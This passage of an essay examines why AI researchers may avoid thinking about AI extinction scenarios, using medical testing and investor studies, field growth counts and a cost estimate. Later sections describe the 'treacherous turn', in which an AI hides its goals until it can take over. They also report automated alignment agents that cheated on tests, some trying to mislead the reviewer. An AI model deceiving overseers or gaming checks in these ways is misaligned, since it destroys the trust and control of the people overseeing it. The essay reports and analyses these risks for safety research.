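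A third experiment, with a fictional disease, gave weaker support. Participants rated their fear of the milder version at 4.4 out of 7 and of the worse version at 6.1, but about 15% avoided the test for each version. Some people delayed testing longer for the worse disease, while others behaved as if only the usefulness of the information mattered. Fear therefore doesn't reliably produce avoidance, at least when people are imagining the disease.

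### A test that few people take

Huntington disease is a closer match for the threat of human extinction than herpes, which is mild by comparison. It gradually destroys a person's control of their movements and their ability to think, usually starting in middle age, and kills them about 20 years after it begins. It has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, and a blood test can show for certain whether they have.

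*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk of Huntington's disease who hadn't taken the genetic test when they joined a long-running study. Only about 7% took it over the next ten years. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the required consultations might double the total cost. That is little compared with what is at stake in the decisions that depend on the result, such as whether to have children and when to retire.

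Many of those who stayed untested were far too optimistic. Doctors examined them regularly for signs of the disease but didn't tell them the results. Untested people with unmistakable signs put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance at all. Those who were uncertain also retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't have the gene, while people who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire.

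Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which an untested person can choose what to believe. Believing that they are healthy makes the future pleasant to think about, but they may then plan for the wrong life. A test takes away the choice of belief. Up to a fairly high level of risk, a person takes the test only if

p(Ω − δ) > C

Here p is the chance that they have the gene, Ω is the harm from planning as if they were healthy when they are ill, δ is the weight they give to feelings about the future, and C is the cost of the test. The condition has the same form as p(B − D) > c, the earlier condition for a researcher deciding whether to look into a Singularity scenario. For the genetic test, the benefit B is avoiding bad plans, and the dread D is the loss of a comforting belief.

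As in the earlier arithmetic, stronger evidence can make some people more willing to take the test and others less willing, because a higher risk makes the test more worthwhile if Ω is larger than δ and less worthwhile if Ω is smaller.

In the study, people became more likely to take the test as signs of the disease appeared. This suggests that as evidence mounted, some of them came to care more about avoiding the harm from bad plans than about the comfort of hoping. Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT looks similar. But testing was still uncommon even among people with the clearest signs, so others may have cared more about the comfort.

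Some people may refuse this test because they worry that insurers will learn the result, not because they want to avoid knowing it themselves. Many people who take the test pay for it themselves, probably for the same reason. This worry is a weaker explanation for the mistaken beliefs, because someone who only feared their insurer would have no reason to tell researchers that they couldn't have the gene.

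### How common avoidance is, and who avoids

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30% had avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The figures were 24% for diabetes, 29% for cancer, 32% for HIV, 40% for Huntington disease and 41% for Alzheimer's disease. The order suggests that people avoid information more when they can do less about the disease, though the Alzheimer's figure rests on only three studies and is very uncertain.

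The 30% figure is much higher than the share who paid to avoid a herpes test, partly because it includes much looser kinds of avoidance, such as putting off seeing a doctor or never returning for HIV results. Some of these people were surely just busy. Most of the studies were observational, and only 3% had registered their plans in advance.

The review is more useful for showing which characteristics are associated with avoidance. Correlations can range from −1 to 1, and a positive one means that people with more of the characteristic tend to avoid more.

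| Characteristic | Correlation with avoidance |
|---|---|
| Expecting stigma | 0.36 |
| Feeling overloaded with information | 0.26 |
| Fatalism | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 |
| How threatening the disease seems | 0.00 |
| Education | −0.10 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 |
| Confidence in one's ability to manage one's health | −0.28 |

The people who felt most threatened did not avoid information the most, as they would have if dread simply made people look away. One possible reason is that a greater threat leads some people to seek information and others to avoid it, as in the herpes experiment, so the effects cancel out. The correlation between threat and avoidance ranged from −0.42 to 0.28 across studies, which is consistent with this explanation. Another possible reason is that a serious threat also makes the information more useful.

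People who felt able to act on unwelcome information avoided it less. Aaronson described the reverse case, not seeing what he could do, when he asked what anyone wanted him to do about AI. But these correlations don't establish cause. Confidence may make people more willing to look at such information, or looking at it may have taught them that they can cope.

The link with stigma may also apply to researchers who keep quiet in front of colleagues, though it comes from only three studies. A person can fear others' judgment without dreading the disease itself.

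Education made little difference, so there is no reason to assume that researchers are immune. Offer and colleagues mention James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had his whole genome sequenced on condition that nobody told him about one gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. His example shows that someone can work happily in a field and still refuse to look at one part of it.

Offer and colleagues also planned to measure how avoidance affects people's health and wellbeing, but they couldn't find enough data. Nobody has a good overall estimate of the harm even in medicine, where the question is much easier to answer.

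### Investors who stop looking

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, studied people who already suspect bad news and can easily find out more. When the stock market falls, investors can guess that their savings have shrunk, but they won't know by how much until they log in to their accounts. Logging in is free. If investors only wanted information for deciding what to buy and sell, they should look most often after large movements in either direction.

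The data came from the Swedish state pension system and from Vanguard, an American investment company. In both countries, people checked their accounts more when the market was rising. For every 1% the market was above its average over the previous four days, Swedes checked just over 1% more often and Vanguard's customers logged in about 5% more often.

People might also log in more when prices are rising because they want to buy shares, so Karlsson and colleagues accounted for trading. In Sweden, the number of people who checked without trading still rose and fell with the market, while the number of trades hardly moved with it once the researchers allowed for checking. They couldn't completely rule out that newspapers cover rising markets more. They also had only daily totals, so they couldn't tell who stopped looking.

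In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016) followed individual accounts and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines, a clear but modest effect.

Investors who don't check their portfolios after a fall may be avoiding information they don't have. But a researcher who already knows the argument about AI risk, as Bengio did for years, may learn little from the next paper. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) studies something much closer to the researcher's situation. It uses the term "attention utility" for the pleasure or pain of paying attention to something, even when a person already knows it.

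Researchers used records from Barclays Stockbroking, a large British trading platform. Investors logged in more often when a share they had recently bought was rising, even after allowing for the wider market, so they must already have had some idea how the share was doing. Among those who logged in on a Saturday, people whose share had gained on Friday were more likely to log in again on Sunday, even though the markets were closed all weekend and there was nothing new to see.

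Investors whose recent purchase had lost money also traded less in their other shares, and the drop in logins accounted for almost all of this. They were avoiding the losing share, but couldn't reach the others without seeing it.

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues then ran three experiments. In the first, they emailed investors the six-month performance of one of their shares and offered to pay them to answer questions about it. People whose share had risen were 20.8% more likely to take part than people whose share had fallen. Everyone already had the news, so declining couldn't keep anyone from learning it. In the second experiment, doubling the payment affected participation less than whether the share had risen or fallen. In the third, promising extra information about the share had little effect.

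The shares were not assigned at random, so people who held winning shares may have differed in other ways from people who held losing ones. Still, the field data agree with the experiments, and the weekend logins are hard to explain without attention utility.

If researchers behave like these investors, avoidance could slow alignment work in a way that surveys don't measure. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 10%, stand by that estimate, and still not want to spend their working days on the problem. They might also skip ordinary technical papers on alignment because these remind them of the scenario, just as investors neglected their other shares. But the investors had chosen the share that lost money, so the loss reflected on their judgement. The effect may therefore be strongest in people like Bengio, who feel some responsibility for building AI.

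### What frightening messages do

People who want more researchers to work on alignment often begin by describing how badly things could go, which psychologists call a fear appeal. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that people respond defensively to alarming topics by not paying attention, by turning on the person who is alarming them, or by forgetting the message and playing down the threat. Critics of fear appeals still worry about reactions like these, while *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that supporters see improvements in attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

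The best summaries of the research mostly support using fear appeals, under certain conditions. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found that fear appeals are particularly effective in certain circumstances. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found that fear can change people's behavior if they believe they can protect themselves. Fear appeals also seem to work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

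These conditions suit vaccination much better than alignment research. A frightened parent can book an appointment and be finished in a week, whereas useful work on alignment may take years, and no researcher can protect themselves by doing it alone. Fear might get machine-learning researchers to spend an evening reading a paper on alignment, but not to go on to work on it.

Even with vaccination, it is unclear how much fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally good effects on attitudes, intentions and how much information people looked for. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal. This matters for AI because researchers already express concern in surveys, but it is unclear whether they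 will act on it.

Frightening messages can also have unintended effects. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism increased. A vivid account of human extinction might make readers trust AI researchers less without making alignment seem more worthwhile.

Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on avoidance. Showing volunteers a poster reveals how they react to it, but not how many people would have walked past it. The people most likely to avoid a frightening message are also the hardest for a campaign to reach.

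### How far this applies to AI

These studies show that some people will give up money or useful knowledge to avoid feeling bad. AI researchers probably do this sometimes too. But a Singularity scenario differs from a medical result in several ways, some of which would make avoidance more likely and others less likely.

The blood test for Huntington's disease is conclusive, so someone who gets bad news can no longer believe that they are healthy. A researcher who reads a paper about AI risk can still find a flaw in it, or notice that other experts disagree, and feel much as they did before. Reading the paper therefore threatens their hope less than the test would, so people should avoid it less.

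Half of the people born at risk of Huntington disease don't have the mutation, and a test would free them from the fear, but no paper will show a worried researcher that advanced AI is certainly safe. Researchers who keep reading will repeatedly face the possibility that it isn't, without resolving it, which makes continued attention more unpleasant. Their situation is therefore closer to that of the investors who avoided looking at known losses than to that of the students who avoided a herpes test.

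People who refuse a medical result would get most of the benefit from acting on it, so their refusal is strong evidence of something besides indifference. The benefits of alignment research go almost entirely to people other than the researcher, so refusing to think about transformative AI scenarios is much weaker evidence of dread.

A danger that everyone shares could be easier or harder to face than a personal one. People often feel ashamed of herpes, but nobody needs to feel ashamed that AI might kill everyone. However, a researcher's friends may think the whole subject is absurd, whereas a patient's friends usually accept the diagnosis.

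For these reasons, researchers can't simply apply a percentage from medicine to AI. In the herpes experiment, 7 to 12% of people paid to avoid a test. In the Huntington study, 93% went ten years without one. A researcher could use the first figure to argue that avoidance is trivial, or the second to argue that it is nearly universal.

### An experiment on AI researchers

None of these experiments recruited AI researchers, but their designs would adapt quite easily. The cheapest version would copy Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues. It would start from a survey that had asked researchers how likely AI is to cause extinction and how likely it is to bring an extremely good outcome. The experimenters would select everyone who gave both at least a 10% chance. A month later, they would remind each person of one of their two answers, chosen at random, and offer to pay them for 15 minutes of questions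 about it.

The email would contain only the person's own opinion, with no argument or news. If fewer people agreed to discuss extinction than the good outcome, disagreement couldn't explain it, since they had all called extinction a real possibility. Random assignment would also fix the main weakness of the experiment with shares. People might still choose the good outcome because they find it more interesting, so the experimenters should ask about interest beforehand.

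A fuller experiment would include people who think the scenarios are nonsense. The experimenters could invite authors from the main machine-learning conferences, as Gates did, to a paid study of how researchers read unfamiliar work. Everyone would spend 20 minutes reading, so that refusing a text would save no time. Half would be offered a text on how AI far beyond human ability might kill everyone, and half a text on how it might cure most diseases. The two texts would be equally speculative and technical. Each person could give up some of their payment to read a dull text about computer hardware instead.

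People who think superhuman AI is a fantasy should want to avoid reading both texts about equally, while people who dread the scenario should pay more to avoid the first than the second. The experimenters could also tell half of each group that their text ends with a list of open technical problems in their own specialism.

| Main reason for staying away | Which text people pay to escape | Effect of adding open problems |
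|---|---|---|
| They think superhuman AI is a fantasy | Both about equally | Little |
| They prefer their own work | Both about equally | Fewer people escape either text |
| They dread the outcome | Mostly the frightening one | Fewer people escape it, if part of the dread comes from helplessness |

If 10% of people paid to avoid the hopeful text and 20% paid to avoid the frightening one, the experiment would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the open problems removed that difference would take about 1,350 people in total. At a 10% response rate, the experimenters would need to invite 13,500 researchers, which is fewer than AI Impacts invited to its latest survey. If the open problems only halved the difference, detecting that would take nearly 6,000 people, which is probably more than anyone could recruit.

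The payment procedure could also show whether avoidance reduces the amount of work people do. The experimenters would ask each person whether they would give up $5 to escape the text, then $10, and so on up to $50. They would then pick one of those sums at random and carry out the person's choice for it. Chance alone could then produce different outcomes for two researchers who would each pay up to $20. If the draw is $10 for one and $30 for the other, the first escapes the text and the second has to read it or leave the study.

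Six months later, the experimenters could check whether the people who had read the text were more likely to have started any alignment work, and whether they were sleeping worse. The experimenters would have to warn participants from the start that some texts might upset them, and let them stop at any point. That warning would drive away some of the people most prone to avoidance before the experiment began. The experimenters could at least count how many people left after reading it, and compare that with the number who left after an equally long warning about something harmless.

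## The field's own record, and an estimate of what avoidance costs

Nobody has run an experiment like this, so the nearest substitute is the history of the field. For about two decades, AI researchers who talked about human-level machines risked sounding foolish. Then, over roughly a decade, the subject became respectable. If embarrassment or fear was keeping many capable people out of alignment work, the field should have grown as the subject became easier to discuss.

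### After the AI winter

In 1984, while companies were rushing into AI, Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference panel that there was "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years (McDermott, Waldrop et al., *The Dark Ages of AI*, 1985). The boom, which centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, soon ended. When sales slumped, nobody wanted to fund the companies that made them. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and that research grants became harder to get. Some teams carried on under other names, and software built on the same idea as expert systems came to be called "business logic".

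The article finds no sign that established academics left AI in large numbers, but their aims narrowed. Brooks complained that nobody talked about replicating all of human intelligence any more, and that researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described a similar shift from general problem-solving programs to programs expert in one area, though he thought the field was about to return to general programs.

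Yet Brooks (2018) thinks the prospect of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years. If he is right on both points, many people kept hoping for it but stopped mentioning it. It is hard for someone to ask what human-level AI might do to humanity if even mentioning it sounds naive.

Hinton and Bengio kept working on neural networks, which remained marginal until the 2010s, despite years of doubt from their colleagues. Fear for their reputations therefore probably doesn't explain why they took so long to worry about AI. Bengio's own explanation, that he wanted to feel good about his work, fits better.

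### The 2009 panel

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. The panel was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about that future. Its members were prominent researchers, including Etzioni, who later argued against Bostrom. They talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

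Horvitz and Selman chaired an AAAI panel and summarised its findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The panel reviewed earlier writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its members were mostly sceptical about this, a coming singularity, and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better, to help people judge its likelihood and risks.

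This was mostly disagreement, since people who are avoiding a question don't usually spend months discussing it. But the group that considered these outcomes gave some odd advice. It suggested telling the public that they were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on, even though no one had yet done the research some panelists wanted on how likely the outcomes were. A student who read the report would have learned that the experts weren't worried, and might have concluded that only outsiders were.

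The slow pace of AI made the experts' confidence easier to understand. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. But the panel did have a more lasting result, the long-running project that Horvitz (2014) traces to it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the subject became respectable

Selman's slides *Intelligence Explosion* look back on the panel. In 2009, the general feeling was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings about risk came from outside the field, and researchers found them alarmist. About five years after the panel, according to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds.

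Selman thought the main reason for the change was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written programs that could reason and plan, assuming the programs would be given a description of their surroundings. Now that machines could produce that description, the earlier work was more useful. He didn't mention anyone overcoming a fear of the subject. He also found no consensus on what to do, even among researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching.

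In January 2015, AI researchers met people concerned about AI risk at a conference in Puerto Rico, and an open letter published that month called for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Many academics were slower to take alignment seriously. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until quite recently most of them dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor in Montreal and former student of Bengio. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

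People can be too embarrassed to raise the dangers of AI even when their listener already takes them seriously. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official. The writer had urged the other guests to speak their minds about AI, but they went no further than saying that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear weapons. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

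The writer was promoting a book on the subject and collects stories like this, so the dinner may not be typical. The same essay reports that most of the people working in AI who were asked to endorse the book declined to comment, while five of about seven national security professionals praised it strongly. Those who declined may have disagreed with the book or been concerned about their employers' reactions, but some may have found it awkward to agree publicly.

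### Counting people and papers

Counts of alignment researchers are rough. The most detailed public tally covers technical AI safety, which is slightly broader than alignment. It lists about 70 organisations, with an estimated 600 full-time-equivalent staff working on the subject in 2025, compared with an earlier estimate of 300 for 2022. Its compiler guessed each organisation's headcount from its website and publications. The tally probably leaves out many people in universities and in China, and many whose employers don't describe their work as safety. Someone from one university centre on the list pointed out that the centre had about 18 people doing technical work, not 10.

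The tally also assumes that each organisation started at its current size. This overstates how big the field was in the past, so the resulting growth rate of 21% a year may be too low.

Conference papers give a better record of change. A separate project used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences.

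| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The category includes papers on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, which people can write without any interest in human extinction. It excludes preprints and forum posts, where a lot of alignment research appears. The number of alignment researchers has therefore probably not risen a hundredfold, but the subject is plainly no longer unusual at these conferences.

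### What the growth followed

Respectability, money and AI progress all rose over the same years, so timing alone can't separate their effects. The sharpest jump in the share of safety papers came between 2023 and 2024. Researchers submitted all the 2024 papers after both ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement, so either could have encouraged them.

The effect of money is a little easier to isolate. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the project could check had one. Papers without such a link rose from 4 to about 800. The project estimates that it missed around a tenth of the links, but including them would barely change that increase. Safety donors can't have paid directly for most of the growth, though they may have helped indirectly by creating jobs that students wanted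 to prepare for.

AI progress probably mattered most. Selman gave it as the main reason for the earlier change of mood. It also created things to study, since nobody could investigate how chatbots deceive people until chatbots could do it. Progress also helped make the subject respectable, because Hinton and Bengio spoke out after seeing what the new systems could do.

The growth is also some evidence that dread isn't the field's main obstacle. In the earlier arithmetic, stronger evidence of danger makes a frightened researcher less willing to look. The field grew fastest as the danger came to seem closer, so the people who joined mostly weren't reacting that way. Others may have been scared off at the same time, but the counts wouldn't include them. The growth fits better with stigma as an obstacle, because researchers risk less ridicule as a field becomes respectable.

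### Does alignment research need scenarios?

Many of the people writing these papers may never have thought hard about a Singularity scenario. Whether this matters depends on what sort of research they do.

In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an unfinished guide that he later marked as out of date, Nanda sorts alignment research by its motives. Some researchers start with a threat model, a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and look for ways to prevent it. Others do work that should help in many possible futures, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Nanda observes that researchers can agree on how to advance this kind of work while having wildly different reasons for doing it.

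Another of his examples is robustness, which means getting systems to cope with situations unlike their training. Researchers can change an image of a panda in ways that people can't see and cause a program to label it a gibbon with high confidence. Someone can work on this problem without imagining any harm worse than a mislabelled image. But Nanda thinks many AI disasters would be failures of the same general type, in which a system does well in training and then behaves badly in the real world. On this view, a field can use present-day problems to recruit people and still get work that helps with future ones.

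The argument for scenarios is that researchers can't see some problems without them. Nanda describes the "treacherous turn", in which an AI has goals that differ from ours and is clever enough to realise that people would stop it if they knew. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. If a safe system and a treacherous one would each pass a test 95% of the time, a pass is no evidence of which one you have. A researcher who has never pictured this scenario could easily take good behaviour as proof of success.

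The conference papers suggest that researchers have mostly worked on topics that don't require thinking about scenarios. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, and 584 are about attacking AI systems or making them resist attacks. Only 34 concern scheming and deception, and nine concern control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators. Part of the gap exists because people who study scheming often publish elsewhere.

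Scenarios can also mislead researchers. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper takes the risk seriously but warns that researchers who already expect AI to turn on people may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. It adds that most papers on scheming come from a small, tight-knit group. Somebody who has spent years thinking about treacherous turns may be the best person to design a test for them, but may also be too ready to see one in the result.

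So some people in the field need to think about scenarios, especially when choosing which problems to study, but not everyone does. This means avoidance probably does less harm. Someone who can't bear to think about extinction may already be doing useful work on interpretability.

### Other reasons the field is small

A field can stay small for reasons other than fear of its subject. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations outside the AI companies depend on donors, many with strong ties to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI. Universities offer more freedom, but the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary for technical staff at OpenAI.

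Many people who want to work on alignment, and so clearly aren't avoiding the subject, can't get into the field. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones, had about 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, and many similar programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Between them, the programmes expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the estimated size of the whole field in 2025. Either the estimate of the field's size is too low or many of these people won't stay. Organisations say they lack experienced researchers to supervise the newcomers.

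Alignment researchers also make their field hard to find. Many publish on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, where working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member. Krueger reported that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for staying away from the usual machine-learning conferences: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write papers for those conferences, and they were too busy. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on somebody he already knows than to check a stranger. So a computer vision expert who has no fear of the subject might still rarely come across it.

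Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it has little to gain by criticising the circle around that donor. But its evidence about the field's insularity comes mainly from interviews and doesn't show how many people the field has lost as a result.

Other critics think that people who talk about AGI are themselves avoiding the harms AI already causes. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* summarises a report from the NeurIPS conference by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic. Reisner noticed that Bengio warned about future AIs deceiving their creators but didn't mention the fake videos that already affect public debate, and said little about chatbots harming people's mental health. In a keynote talk, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether researchers were having the wrong nightmares. When an audience member complained that the immediate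 risks she had raised were already familiar, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss mass unemployment and human extinction instead.

This sort of avoidance has a plausible motive. An engineer may find it more comfortable to worry about a machine nobody has built than about the chatbot they released last year, because nobody can blame them for the unbuilt machine yet. But Reisner and Tufekci described what people talked about, and people can choose a topic because they think it matters more. To show avoidance, the critics would need evidence that these researchers turn down chances to learn about present harms. AI Impacts' latest survey suggests that researchers in general don't neglect those harms.

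### An estimate with invented numbers

The chain of quantities behind Salamon's worry shows how much these uncertainties matter. Every input in this table is invented.

| Input | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with the skills and within reach | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Share who truly avoid the scenarios | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Share of avoiders who would otherwise switch to alignment | 5% | 20% | 4 |
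| Output compared with a current alignment researcher | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss, in researcher-equivalents | 12.5 | 600 | 48 |

In the low case, 500 people avoid the scenarios, and 25 of them would otherwise have switched to alignment work, each doing half as much as a current researcher. In the high case, 3,000 people avoid them, and 600 would otherwise have switched. Based on the 2025 estimate of 600 people in the field, the loss is equivalent to about 2% of the field's size in the low case and 100% in the high case.

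At 21% growth a year, the field would add 12.5 people in less than six weeks but would take more than three and a half years to add 600. Progress probably wouldn't rise in proportion to the number of researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and the easiest ideas are found first. If it rose with the square root of that number, the high case would mean 41% more progress and the low case 1%.

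The share of people who avoid the topic differs more between the two cases than any other input, by a factor of six, and there is little firm evidence about it. Gates's interviews are consistent with hardly any avoiders or with a quarter of the sample or more. But whatever that share is, the loss could be small if few avoiders would switch to alignment. If only 1% would, the loss in the high case falls from 600 to 30. Gates's interviewees mostly gave ordinary reasons for declining, and people who lose their dread would still have those reasons.

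Researchers' output may also vary far more than the table allows. The field has plenty of beginners and too few people to supervise them, so an extra beginner may take a place that someone equally good would have had, while an extra senior researcher can do their own work and also train others. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are senior, 20% of them avoid the scenarios, and 10% of those would switch, the field is missing 20 senior people. If each would add 2.5 researcher-equivalents, counting the people they train, the loss is 50. If 5% of the 9,000 juniors avoid the scenarios and 10% of those would switch, the field is missing 45 juniors, but if each would add only 0.2, the loss is 9.

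If pride in past work makes experienced researchers more likely to avoid these scenarios, as Bengio's account suggests, avoidance would keep out the people the field most lacks. Reducing it would then do more good among professors than among students, which is a reason to find out who avoids the scenarios as well as how many people do.

The table also leaves out people who already work on alignment but avoid dwelling on the scenarios. Salamon thinks a visceral grasp of the problem improves research. If a fifth of the 600 would do 10% more useful work with such a grasp, the field is losing another 12 researcher-equivalents, about as much as the total loss in the low case.

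### When AI does the research

All of these figures assume that people do the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much of it AI can do instead. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, social bias and privacy violations. Some of these are the present harms that critics accuse the field of ignoring.

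For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small language model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested it. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

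The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests for each failure with a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on a second scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero.

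For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues paid the people $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, excluding the cost of training and testing the small models, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

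The contest favored the agents, who could test and revise their ideas while the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Another comparison is better evidence of the value of an extra researcher. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. Someone who would have spent their career suggesting fixes for failures like these may soon add very little, whether or not they are afraid of the subject.

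People still had to decide what counted as a failure and how to measure it. The agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist, and Chen and colleagues list unknown failures as one of the main dangers of automating this work. Some of these failures may appear only in systems more capable than today's. To look for them in advance, somebody has to imagine what such a system might do, which avoiders prefer not to do. Automation could therefore take over the alignment work that people can comfortably do without imagining scenarios, so that more of the remaining work requires it.

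This could lower or raise the estimate. If AI makes 80% of what the missing researchers would have done almost worthless, the high case falls from 600 researcher-equivalents to 120. But one good new test can direct hundreds of automated experiments, so the remaining 20% may become more valuable. If it becomes five times as valuable, the loss is back at 600. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of AI. If that worked, the remaining 20% would need fewer people too.

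In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version's score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was working to raise that score on the same kind of audit. A high score doesn't show that the model would behave well in situations the audit doesn't cover.

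*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why this is dangerous. Even if no AI is sabotaging the research, its results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. The developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned their next system. The risk is greatest in work that people find hard to check. Even with clear tests to rely on, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these attempts just resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer.

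A person who checks such results has to keep asking how they could be wrong and what would happen if they were. Someone who can't bear to think about the consequences has a reason to stop looking for errors. Bengio looked for a reassuring argument and didn't find one, but an automated research programme could produce hundreds of reassuring results. One avoider who approves a flawed result at a leading company could do more damage than the absence of all the missing researchers in the low case.

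## Methods meant to make sustained thinking safer

Checking automated research means keeping unpleasant possibilities in mind for months or years. Salamon thinks people can learn to do this without becoming disoriented, and in a 2019 answer about CFAR's purpose she argued for teaching them. Her argument has four premises: people who take Singularity scenarios seriously keep making the same errors, those errors have fixes, earlier groups discovered some of the fixes, and an institution can pass them on.

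Salamon had seen each error on her list several times, which supports the premise that they recur. But many of the people she saw had read the same forum and had friends in common, so some of the errors may come from those shared influences rather than from thinking about the scenarios. A computer vision researcher who learned about AI risk from the news last year might never make these errors, and might make others that CFAR has no tools for.

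Some of the errors may have no fix. A reader told Salamon that some of the confusions on her list still confused them, such as whether arguments that we live in a simulation should affect how they treat a normal day, and asked whether she had found the answers. Philosophers haven't agreed on any, so a tool can at most help someone live with an open question. Salamon also says that people often get over these confusions, so a tool has to do better than time alone. If eight out of ten people would recover within six months anyway, a workshop after which eight out of ten recover in the same period hasn't raised the recovery rate, even if all eight credit it.

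The people who recommend these methods are mostly those who coped and stayed in the field, and they don't necessarily know what helped them. Someone who learned a technique in the same month that they began sleeping properly can't tell which of the two helped, and the people for whom the technique failed may no longer be in the field to report it.

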